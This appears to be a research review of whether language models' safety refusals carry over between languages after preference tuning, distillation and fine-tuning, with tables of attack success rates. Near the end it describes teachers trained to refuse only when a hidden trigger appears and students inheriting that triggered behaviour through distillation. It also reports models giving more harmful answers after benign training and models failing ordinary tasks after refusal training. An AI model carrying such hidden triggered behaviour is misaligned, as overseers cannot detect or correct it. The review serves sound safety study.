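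The closest comparison to safety is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team looked for features that respond to toxic text in 13 languages. The team compared versions of Qwen3 1.7B and 8B that had been pretrained but not post-trained, so differences in safety tuning can't explain the results. In the 8B model, the features overlapped somewhat more between languages, and those chosen using English text detected toxicity in other languages more reliably. Amharic, Arabic and Chinese remained difficult for both models. But both models are small, and detecting toxic text is different from refusing a request.

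Studies of general ability also find an advantage for larger models, though sometimes a small one. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models transferred knowledge between languages better in every model family tested, but the gains shrank as models grew. Longpre and colleagues found that languages that help each other in pretraining do so modestly more in larger models. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 improves more slowly with size than raw accuracy suggests. Models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters kept about 50% to 80% of their accuracy when moving to another language, so transfer still works in very small models.

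The model family may matter as much as size. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares how five models share features between languages when reasoning. The patterns were very similar in the two Qwen models but differed between families.

#### Does less sharing lower the scores?

The evidence is weakest here because none of these studies measured both sharing between languages and harmfulness scores in models of different sizes. The study of shared neurons comes closest. It found that languages that share more of these neurons with English have lower ASRs, but it didn't compute harmfulness scores.

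The amount of training text in a language could also produce both effects. A model trained on little Amharic may share few features between Amharic and English, and may also give harmful Amharic prompts low scores, without the first causing the second. A larger model trained on the same amount of Amharic might have the same problem.

#### Do lower scores cause fewer refusals?

The evidence here is stronger because researchers changed the scores and refusals changed with them. But after they raised the scores, Qwen and Llama still answered about a quarter of all the harmful low-resource prompts even though the classifier had flagged them, so something besides the score must have prevented those refusals.

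#### Could training produce the same pattern?

Low scores could also come from missing safety training. A model trained on few or no Amharic refusals could give harmful Amharic prompts low scores at any size, so measuring the scores in one small model can't show whether the cause is missing training or a lack of capacity.

Retraining provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained about half a percent of the parameters in their two 8B models on English refusals and their translations. The average attack success rate on one test fell from 15.6% to 1.1% for Qwen and from 30.2% to 0.2% for Llama. Both models evidently had enough capacity to refuse these prompts in languages such as Bengali and Nepali. The experiment didn't include Amharic or Yoruba, where a lack of capacity could still be part of the problem.

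## Does preference tuning in one language carry over to others, and does size help?

Preference tuning in one language can carry over very well to others, but a larger model doesn't always benefit more. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained Llama 8B and 70B on the same English refusals, the 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the 70B in low-resource European languages, but it also stopped replying to many of those prompts in the user's language. When the training data covered all 12 languages, the 70B did much better than the 8B.

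### How an English example can change an answer in Slovenian

The older way to do preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, adjusts the language model to minimise this loss, averaged over all the training pairs:

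L = −log σ( β·log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β·log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

- **x** is the prompt, **y₊** the better answer and **y₋** the worse one.
- **π(y|x)** is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.
- **π₀(y|x)** is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before the training.
- **β** controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. A higher value keeps it closer.
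- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt is an English request for help with a false insurance claim, y₊ is a refusal, and y₋ explains how to do it. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Later, the logarithm might be 10 for the refusal and −20 for the harmful answer. Such large changes are normal because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × 30 = 3, σ(3) is 0.95, and the loss falls to 0.05. The pair's influence on further updates falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

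The training pair is in English, but the model uses the same parameters for Slovenian. If the update strengthens the link between refusing and an internal signal of harm that both languages share, the model will also become more likely to refuse the Slovenian version of the request. If the update only links the English word "fraud" to the words "I can't help", the Slovenian answer may not change. Either change reduces the loss on the English pair.

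The formula also allows some side effects. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so both answers can become less likely as long as the worse one falls further. The frozen copy restrains the model only on the training prompts, so in English-only training the loss doesn't penalise changes in how the model answers Slovenian prompts.

### Toxic text in 17 languages

Early evidence for this kind of transfer came from a different task, making models write less toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. They then gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

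| | Parameters trained | Before DPO | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | all | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | all | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Preference tuning in English can therefore change how even a model with 1.3 billion parameters behaves in many other languages. The larger models improved less, but this is little evidence about the effect of size. Li and colleagues trained only small add-on components in the 7B and 8B models to save memory, and they think this is very likely why those models improved less.

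In mGPT, they traced the transfer to neurons that several languages share. Using English text, they found 36 neurons, out of about 197,000, that contributed to toxic output. Some of these promoted related words in several languages at once. Suppressing all 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also made these neurons less active in every language.

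If transfer depends on shared activity, it should be strongest for languages that the model represents most like English. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval, which finds a sentence's English translation by comparing activations. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy in mGPT also had larger drops in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech did worst. Those four also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining, so the amount of text could explain both results.

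### Refusals in Hausa and Igbo

Refusals seemed to spread much less. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated an English safety dataset into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They used the data to train the pretrained Llama 2 7B with SFT and with RLHF, and also tested Meta's chat version of the model. The table shows the share of harmful answers, excluding irrelevant ones.

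| | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF in all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

SFT reduced harmful answers by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the low-resource ones, although the training data covered all ten languages equally. RLHF reduced them by only 2.4 points in the low-resource languages because its reward model did no better than guessing there. The model picked the better answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% in high-resource languages.

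Shen and colleagues traced the problem to pretraining, in which the model had seen too little Hausa or Igbo to benefit from later safety data. As evidence, they ran the same SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. ALMA gave fewer harmful answers than Llama 2 in low-resource languages (68.2% against 70.6%), but its rate was also 2.4 points lower in high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining did not narrow the gap between the two groups.

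Poor translation is another possible cause. A translation model with 1.3 billion parameters produced both the training data and the test prompts, and its Kamba or Igbo text may have been too garbled to learn from.

The low-resource figures are also based on a minority of the answers. Even the chat version gave relevant answers to only 36.8% of low-resource prompts, compared with 90.8% of high-resource ones.

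### Why toxicity and refusal may transfer differently

To avoid toxic text, a model only has to stop producing certain words and themes. It doesn't need to understand the prompt, and any harmless continuation counts as a success, even a clumsy one. If the same neurons promote insults in many languages, suppressing those neurons through training in English also reduces insults in the other languages.

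Refusing a harmful request requires more than recognizing offensive words. A request for help with fraud may contain none, so a model that is weak in Hausa may fail to detect the harm. Even a model that detects it may still not refuse.

But the two studies also tested different languages. Li and colleagues covered only high- and medium-resource languages, because their toxicity scorer supported no others, while Shen and colleagues found the weakest transfer in languages with very little text. The two papers don't show how well refusals would spread to a language like Czech, a question the RefusEU experiments help answer.

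### The same refusals for Llama 8B and 70B

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from versions of Llama 8B and 70B without refusals, because a released model already has safety training in an unknown mix of languages, which would hide the effect of new training. They ran DPO on the RefusEU training pairs in four mixtures of languages. The table shows ASR on the RefusEU test. The low-resource languages are again Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

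| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

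Training on English refusals alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language at both sizes. Fewer than 3,000 English pairs brought the 8B model's attack success rate in low-resource languages down to 3.29%, compared with 18.49% for Meta's released 8B model. Refusals can spread from English to languages like Czech, so the weak transfer that Shen and colleagues found isn't a general property of refusals.

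The 70B model benefited less than the 8B from English-only training, which left it with a language gap of 7.9 points, against 1.5 for the 8B. Most of the difference comes from Slovenian and Slovak. In Slovenian, the 70B still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests and the 8B to 2.1%. In Slovak, the figures were 13.5% and 3.6%. The two models were nearly level in Polish and Czech.

With more languages, the ranking reversed. The 70B improved even when the added languages were all high-resource, and training on all 12 brought its low-resource ASR down to 0.77%. The 8B did worse in the low-resource languages with all 12 than with English alone. (Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mixture gave the lowest ASR for both models, but by their own figures it gave the highest overall ASR of the four for the 8B.)

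The balanced mixture also has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, and the model trained on each for the same number of passes. Some of the 70B's improvement may come from more training, whatever the language. A run with 34,668 English pairs would have separated the two effects.

### Safe answers in the wrong language

The 8B's advantage after English-only training looks much smaller after accounting for language consistency. Before that training, the 8B replied in the language of the prompt 74% of the time in Slovak and 82% to 88% in Czech, Slovenian and German. English-only DPO reduced these rates by 41 to 50 percentage points, leaving 23.4% in Slovak. The 70B stayed at 99% or more in every language.

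If ASR and language consistency describe the same answers, together they tightly limit how many answers could have been both safe and in the right language. This table gives averages for the six low-resource languages.

| | ASR | In the prompt's language | Safe and in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, English only | 3.3% | 49% | 46–49% |
| 70B, English only | 9.1% | nearly 100% | 91% |
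| 8B, all 12 languages | 6.0% | 70% | 64–70% |
| 70B, all 12 languages | 0.8% | nearly 100% | 99% |

By this measure, the 70B is well ahead with either mixture. This difference may also help explain the odd ASR result. If the 8B slips into English when it reads a Slovak request, it can use the refusals it has just learned in English, while the 70B stays in Slovak, where it has had no such training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B drifted just as far in Czech and German, where its ASR was about the same as the 70B's.

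The drift isn't simply English refusals displacing other languages either. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After training on German refusals alone, it answered German prompts in German only 17% of the time. In the balanced run, it answered French prompts in French only 22% of the time.

DPO itself may be partly responsible. Both answers in a German pair are in German, so training never rewards the model for choosing German over English. Both answers can also become less likely during training, which may make German wording in general less likely relative to English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) offers a similar hypothesis for why preference tuning made models mix languages more.

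#### Did the models learn to refuse everything?

The preferred response in every RefusEU pair is a refusal, so the training never encourages a model to answer a harmless question. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Scores on Global MMLU fell by less than half a point on average, but a multiple-choice test is a poor check on whether a model still answers ordinary requests.

A smaller test gave more worrying results. The models attempted 50 short, harmless tasks in each language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it did the task. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model's average score fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only DPO and to 1.71 after balanced DPO. The 70B model's average fell from 4.15 to 3.48 and 3.31, respectively.

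An average of 1.14 means that the 8B model failed almost every task. It may have refused, replied in English or answered badly, and the scores don't distinguish between these. Its ASR of 3.29% is therefore not good evidence that it learned to tell harmful Slovak requests from harmless ones. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid part of this problem by mixing refusals with answers to harmless prompts in their training data.

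### Twelve languages, one at a time

The single-language runs show which training languages are good at carrying refusals over to other languages, at least for the 8B model. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested each of the 12 resulting models in all 12 languages. Here are eight of the models, with results in the other 11 languages averaged.

| Trained on | ASR in that language | ASR in the other 11 | Replies in the prompt's language, other 11 |
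|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 65% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 45% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 46% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% | 60% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% | 88% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% | 83% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 42% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 60% |

English is the best source language by ASR. In seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian and Portuguese, training on English gave a lower ASR than training on the language itself.

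Latvian is the worst source language, but training on Latvian refusals still cut the model's harmful answers by more than half. The rate fell from 75% to 35% on English requests and from 79% to 33% on Polish ones.

Latvian may be a weaker source because Llama knows it less well, so what it learns from Latvian text is less connected to its other languages. Less informative Latvian pairs are a less likely explanation. In a sample of 100 pairs per language, a reviewer judged the "worse" answer to be dangerous in 93 English pairs and only 63 Latvian ones, but the French figure was also 63, and French was the second-best source.

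The ranking by ASR again partly reflects language drift. The French-trained model had an ASR of 1.4% in Slovenian, but it answered in Slovenian only 3.4% of the time. The Italian-trained model had an ASR of 10.6% there and answered in Slovenian 76% of the time. But drift doesn't guarantee a low ASR. The Lithuanian-trained model drifted the most of the eight and still had the second-highest ASR.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that transfer works better between related languages. Training on Spanish gave an ASR of 1.9% in Portuguese, and training on Portuguese gave 2.1% in Spanish. Slovak refusals carried over best to Czech, at 4.6%. But there are large exceptions. Italian refusals left an ASR of 12.4% in Spanish, a higher rate than Slovenian refusals left, and training on English carried over to Portuguese better than training on Spanish did. How well the model knows the source language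 seems to matter at least as much as how closely the languages are related.

Results for reasoning partly differ. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained nine base models in 11 languages with reinforcement learning and found that English was often not the best source language. For two Qwen3 models, Bengali transferred best to Chinese. But Swahili was a clearly worse source than the others, much like Latvian in the preference-tuning results.

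### What one pair of models can show about size

The two Llama models were trained on the same pairs with the same method, but they differed in more than size. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, lists the 8B model's starting point as a merge of Llama 3 models with further tuning, while the 70B model started from Llama 3.1.

That may explain some of the drift. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B often switches into English, and describes Llama 3.1 8B as optimised for several languages. In RefusEU's low-resource languages, the released Llama 3.1 8B replied in the right language 99.7% of the time, but the 8B starting point did so only 84% of the time before any of the new training. A small model can therefore stay in the right language, and the drift may be due more to this starting point than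 to its size.

The 70B may also have had fewer training updates. Krasnodębska and colleagues used twice as many machines for it, with the same number of pairs per processor. Unless they split the larger model across processors, each update averaged over twice as many pairs, so the 70B got half as many updates at the same learning rate. In the English-only run, that might have been enough updates for it to learn refusals in English, but not enough for them to carry over fully to Slovenian.

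They also report only one run for each setting, so differences of a few points could come from chance, such as the order of the training pairs. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies how harmless training data affects safety and uses a stronger design, with two sizes from each of three model families and three random seeds per language. But its largest models have 4 billion parameters, so it can't fill this gap.

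Results from other model families and tasks don't show a consistent effect of size. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), the same English-only math training helped Qwen2.5 1.5B more across languages than Qwen2.5 7B, perhaps because the smaller model had more room to improve. In *CroCo* (2026), multilingual DPO improved the general answers of both a 3B and a 9B model in all seven languages tested. So not every small model has the trouble that the 8B Llama had with 12 languages.

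The tuning method also matters. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes MPO, a newer method that doesn't need preference pairs in each language and consistently beats DPO on cross-lingual safety tests. A small model that drifts or transfers poorly under DPO might do better with another method.

The results only partly support the capacity explanation. If capacity were the main limit on spreading refusals from English, the 70B should have had a smaller language gap than the 8B after English-only training, but its gap was larger. After balanced training, the 70B's gap was 0.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the 8B, and the 70B kept answering in the right language. This fits the idea that a large model can learn to refuse in many languages at once, while a small one has to give something up.

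Still, the 8B learned to refuse most harmful Latvian requests from a few thousand examples, so it has the capacity to do so. An 8B model may learn this less well in languages with less training text. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that after DPO, the attack success rate in Swahili was still 94.9% for Qwen3 8B and 53.3% for Llama 3 8B. In the seven other languages shown for both models, which include Bengali and Javanese, the rate was at most 23.2% for Qwen and 9.2% for Llama.

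## What does distillation into a small model keep and lose?

Distillation passes on abilities more reliably than refusals. When researchers trained three small models to copy a much safer model's answers in ten languages, two of them became less safe. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe, so much of the loss probably comes from retraining a small model, regardless of where the answers came from. Larger students seem to lose less, but the models compared differ in family as well as size.

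### Two ways to copy a teacher

In distillation, developers train a student model, usually a small one, to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The simplest way is to collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and train the student on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This requires only the teacher's answers, so it also works with commercial models whose developers share nothing else.

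The other way is to copy the teacher's output probabilities. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the student learns to match the whole list. The two methods minimise different losses at each step of the answer:

answer loss = −log q(w)

probability loss = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

- **w** is the token that the teacher actually wrote.
- **p** and **q** are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a token.
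- **Σ** adds up the results for every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose a teacher model has a 70% chance of starting its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry", a 20% chance of starting with "I" and a 10% chance of starting with "Sure". The student's chances are 40%, 20% and 40%. If the teacher writes "Sorry", the answer loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92, and the student can reduce it only by making "Sorry" more likely. The probability loss is 0.25 and reaches zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, including the 10% chance of "Sure". A student that copies probabilities can therefore pick up a weakness that doesn't appear in the written answers.

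Developers can also combine the two losses. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, weight them equally and take the reference answers for the first loss from a dataset.

### How developers make compact models

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes in detail how Mistral made three smaller models from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. Mistral removed parts of the model to get one with 14 billion parameters, then trained it to match the original's output probabilities. It repeated the process to get models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. During supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to match the output probabilities of a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3. Mistral then trained them with a version of direct preference optimization, in which a reward model ranked pairs of each model's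 own answers.

Distillation saves a lot of training. The Ministral models needed 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Mistral also found that a stronger teacher produced a better student in post-training but not in pretraining. This is mildly encouraging for refusals, which models mostly learn in post-training. But Mistral's benchmarks cover knowledge, maths, code, images and chat quality, and don't include a safety test in any language.

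Other families use distillation too. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that it benefited the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and that DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning generated by its R1 model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both stages of training as similar to Gemma 3's, so the small Gemma 4 models probably had a teacher as well. Gemma 4's safety policies are organised by kind of harm, such as hate speech or dangerous instructions, rather than by language.

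Distillation, like size and safety data, could therefore explain why a small Gemma or Qwen model refuses less consistently than a large one.

### Copying refusals in ten languages

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models can learn refusals from a safer model's answers. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied safety neurons.) They gave about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three small models on its answers, training only add-on components with about 0.5% as many parameters as each model.

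They tested the students on MultiJail, the 315 prompts that native speakers translated for Deng and colleagues. Only four of its ten languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) were in the training data. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table shows attack success rates (ASR).

| | All ten languages | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Language gap |
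|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 1.5 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 5.0% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 4.3 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, after | 21.6% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.3% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 5.7% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 8.0% | 5.3 points |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 8.3% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 14.1% | 9.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 12.5% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 20.2% | 11.6 points |
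| Llama 3 8B, after | 13.9% | 9.2% | 13.8% | 20.4% | 11.2 points |

The high-resource average excludes English. The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

Gemma gave more than four times as many harmful answers after distillation from a safer teacher model. The safety gap between languages nearly doubled for both Gemma and Qwen, although Gemma also refused much less often in high-resource languages.

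These figures come from single runs, and Llama's increase did not recur in three others, where its ASR was between 11.7% and 12.0%, slightly below where it started. (The average of all four runs is 12.4%, although the paper prints 12.7%.) But the share of safe answers in those three runs fell from 77.3% to about 71%, because more answers were invalid. The increases for Gemma and Qwen are more reliable, with averages of 19.7% and 8.6% over five runs each.

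#### Swahili and Javanese

The training data contained no Swahili or Javanese, and the student models changed in opposite ways. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid. Afterwards, fewer were invalid and more were harmful. Part of Qwen's apparent loss of safety is therefore a gain in fluency without a matching increase in refusals.

Llama's attack success rate fell by about 3% in both languages. In Javanese, invalid answers halved and safe ones rose by 77%. Refusals can therefore carry over to a language missing from the distillation data, at least when the student model is already reasonably good at the language.

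#### Removing the borderline answers

Many of o1-mini's answers weren't plain refusals. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it discussed motorways and unemployment before explaining why these couldn't be separated from his crimes. After training, Gemma answered the same question with a list of his ideas. It had apparently learned to engage with the question without learning the limits of an acceptable answer.

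Zhang and colleagues had another model sort all the training answers. It classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline answers like the one about Hitler. The remaining 9.7% fitted neither description, and this group could include irrelevant answers and ones that went along with a harmful request. They then retrained the students on the simple refusals only:

| | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
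|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

After filtering, Qwen and Llama were safer than before any distillation, and Gemma lost much less safety, so the content of the answers matters a great deal. The borderline answers may not be solely responsible, because the filter also removed the answers that fitted neither description.

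The filtered students may also have learned to refuse harmless questions, which training on 16,000 short refusals could easily cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. All three students still solved most of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, so they didn't refuse everything, but their scores were 4 to 9 points lower than before training.

Those maths scores also cast doubt on one of the paper's explanations, that the students forgot their earlier safety training along with other things. With the full set of answers, Gemma and Llama lost almost the same amount in maths (7.6 and 7.8 points), so general forgetting can't explain why only Gemma lost many refusals.

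### Do larger students lose less?

Gemma 2 2B was the smallest student and did worst, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three mid-sized models.

| | ASR before | ASR after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | +16.6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.76% | 11.6% | +6.84 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | +2.6 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.86% | 7.71% | +0.85 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | +1.4 points |
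| Llama 2 13B | 3.17% | 11.6% | +8.43 points |

They conclude that the model family is a more plausible explanation than size, because Gemma again had a large increase. Family clearly matters, since Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B are close in size but differ by 6 points. But the table also fits an effect of size. The bigger Gemma's increase was less than half the smaller one's, and the bigger Qwen's was a third of the smaller one's. Llama is the exception, and Llama 2, not Gemma, lost the most among the mid-sized models.

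Only the two Qwen models belong to the same generation. The two Gemma models differ in their original safety training as well as their size, and so do Llama 2 and Llama 3. Even the Qwen result is modest, because the two models ended up with nearly the same rate of harmful answers, and the 14B's rate rose less partly because it started higher.

So size may have an effect, but three pairs are too few to establish one. The experiment also included no model above 14 billion parameters, so we can't draw conclusions from it about large students.

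### Is distillation to blame, or any further training?

Zhang and colleagues didn't train the same students on harmless data for comparison. Other studies have trained similar models on harmless data, and many of those models also became less safe.

#### Harmless data in nine languages

For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts and answers, translated from English into eight other languages. They fine-tuned each model on one language at a time and tested it with 440 harmful prompts. Here are the rates of harmful answers to English prompts for the three smallest models:

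| | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Gemma gave more than twice as many harmful answers after training on data with no harmful content. Training on Portuguese and Hindi data weakened its safety in English more than training on English data did. Even with gentler training settings, the rate of harmful answers rose to between 37% and 45%.

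Qwen seems to have become safer, but it also began to answer fewer harmless prompts, so it may simply have stopped working properly.

The models with 3 to 4 billion parameters generally changed less, but an English test could still miss the damage. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed in English after training on English data, but after training on Portuguese data it gave four times as many harmful answers in Portuguese. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful answers and Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters gave fewer, as the smaller models had. Size therefore seems to affect how much a model changes, while its family has more influence on whether it gives more or fewer harmful answers.

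This study doesn't completely separate fine-tuning from distillation, because the models also learned from answers written by a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

#### Harmless data written by people

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) test that point better in *Lost in Refusal*. They fine-tuned Cohere's Tiny Aya Global on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard model then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to 291 of the MultiJail prompts, up from 5.2% before the training. The English rate didn't change detectably. When they repeated the training with 519 examples that people had written or edited, the Korean rate still rose by 9.4 points, so the damage doesn't require a teacher model.

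The increase doesn't require Korean training data either. Training on only English and Chinese gave a flagged rate of about 18% in Korean. The increases in Thai and Javanese, which were never in the training data, were almost as large as in Korean. In Swahili, the flagged rate hardly changed but refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.3 points, so the guard's count isn't enough by itself.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also asked native speakers to read Korean answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. Three readers from outside the team confirmed the increase, but found it only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard had measured. The guard also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless prompts, so a change in style probably accounted for some of its flags.

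The same problem could affect the results for o1-mini's students. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human raters and found it slightly stricter, but they used only answers from after the training. The comparison therefore can't show whether GPT-4o judged the earlier answers the same way. A change from 5% to about 20% is probably too large for the judge alone to explain, but Qwen's change of 3 points is less certain.

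#### Adding the teacher's probabilities

Budathoki and colleagues compared fine-tuning with distillation on the same data, in English only. They trained small models on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions with reference answers. Fine-tuning used only the answers, while distillation also used a larger model's output probabilities. The table shows ASR on the SORRY-Bench and HarmBench tests after training in each model's normal chat format.

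| | SORRY-Bench: before | Answers alone | With probabilities | HarmBench: before | Answers alone | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Training on the answers alone raised ASR in all six comparisons. Adding the teacher's probabilities raised it further in three and lowered it slightly in the other three. Average ASR across the table rose from 20% to 32% with the answers alone and to 36% with the probabilities added. By this rough measure, fine-tuning caused about three quarters of the increase and the teacher caused the rest.

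The format of the training data mattered at least as much. Distillation raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 51.4% when the data included the special tokens that mark a chat, but only to 19.2% without them. The students trained without these tokens were safer but followed instructions less well.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the anonymous 2025 paper *To Distill or Not to Distill* found that every type of distillation it tested could weaken safety, and that copying probabilities did about 50% more damage than copying answers. The paper links this to students becoming less certain about individual tokens when they respond to harmful prompts. In the smaller comparison by Budathoki and colleagues, Llama fits this result but Qwen doesn't.

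These experiments suggest that almost any further training can disturb a small model's refusals. A teacher's refusals may make up for the damage if they are clear enough, as they did for Llama and Qwen after filtering.

### Which of a teacher's habits get through?

A developer wants the student model to inherit the teacher's abilities and refusals but not its faults. The type of distillation and the type of behaviour both affect what the student learns.

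Mansurov and colleagues gave each teacher model one of two hidden properties. Some teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, a science test. Others had learned to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as a particular combination of common words. Student models then learned from harmless material unrelated to either property.

The test knowledge passed easily from teacher to students. Students' average GPQA scores rose by 4.8 points whether they copied the teacher's answers to Dolly prompts or its output probabilities. Scores rose by about 3 points even when the teacher's answers were only lists of numbers, although some of this gain also appeared in a control with an ordinary teacher.

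Students learned the triggered refusals only through their teachers' probabilities. When the trigger was present, the teachers refused at least 99% of the time. This table shows how often their students refused under the same condition.

| Teacher and student | Student copied answers | Student copied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B to 1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B to 0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
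| Gemma 4B to 4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 4B to 2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Refusing harmful Swahili requests resembles a triggered refusal, because both happen only under a certain condition. If the distillation data contains no harmful Swahili prompts, the student has little chance to learn this behavior from the teacher's written answers, though it might learn some of it from the teacher's output probabilities. This is only an analogy, since Mansurov and colleagues didn't compare languages.

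The smaller students inherited less of the triggered behaviour, which fits the capacity explanation. But a student the same size as its teacher also starts from the same parameters, which probably makes the teacher's hidden behaviours easier to copy.

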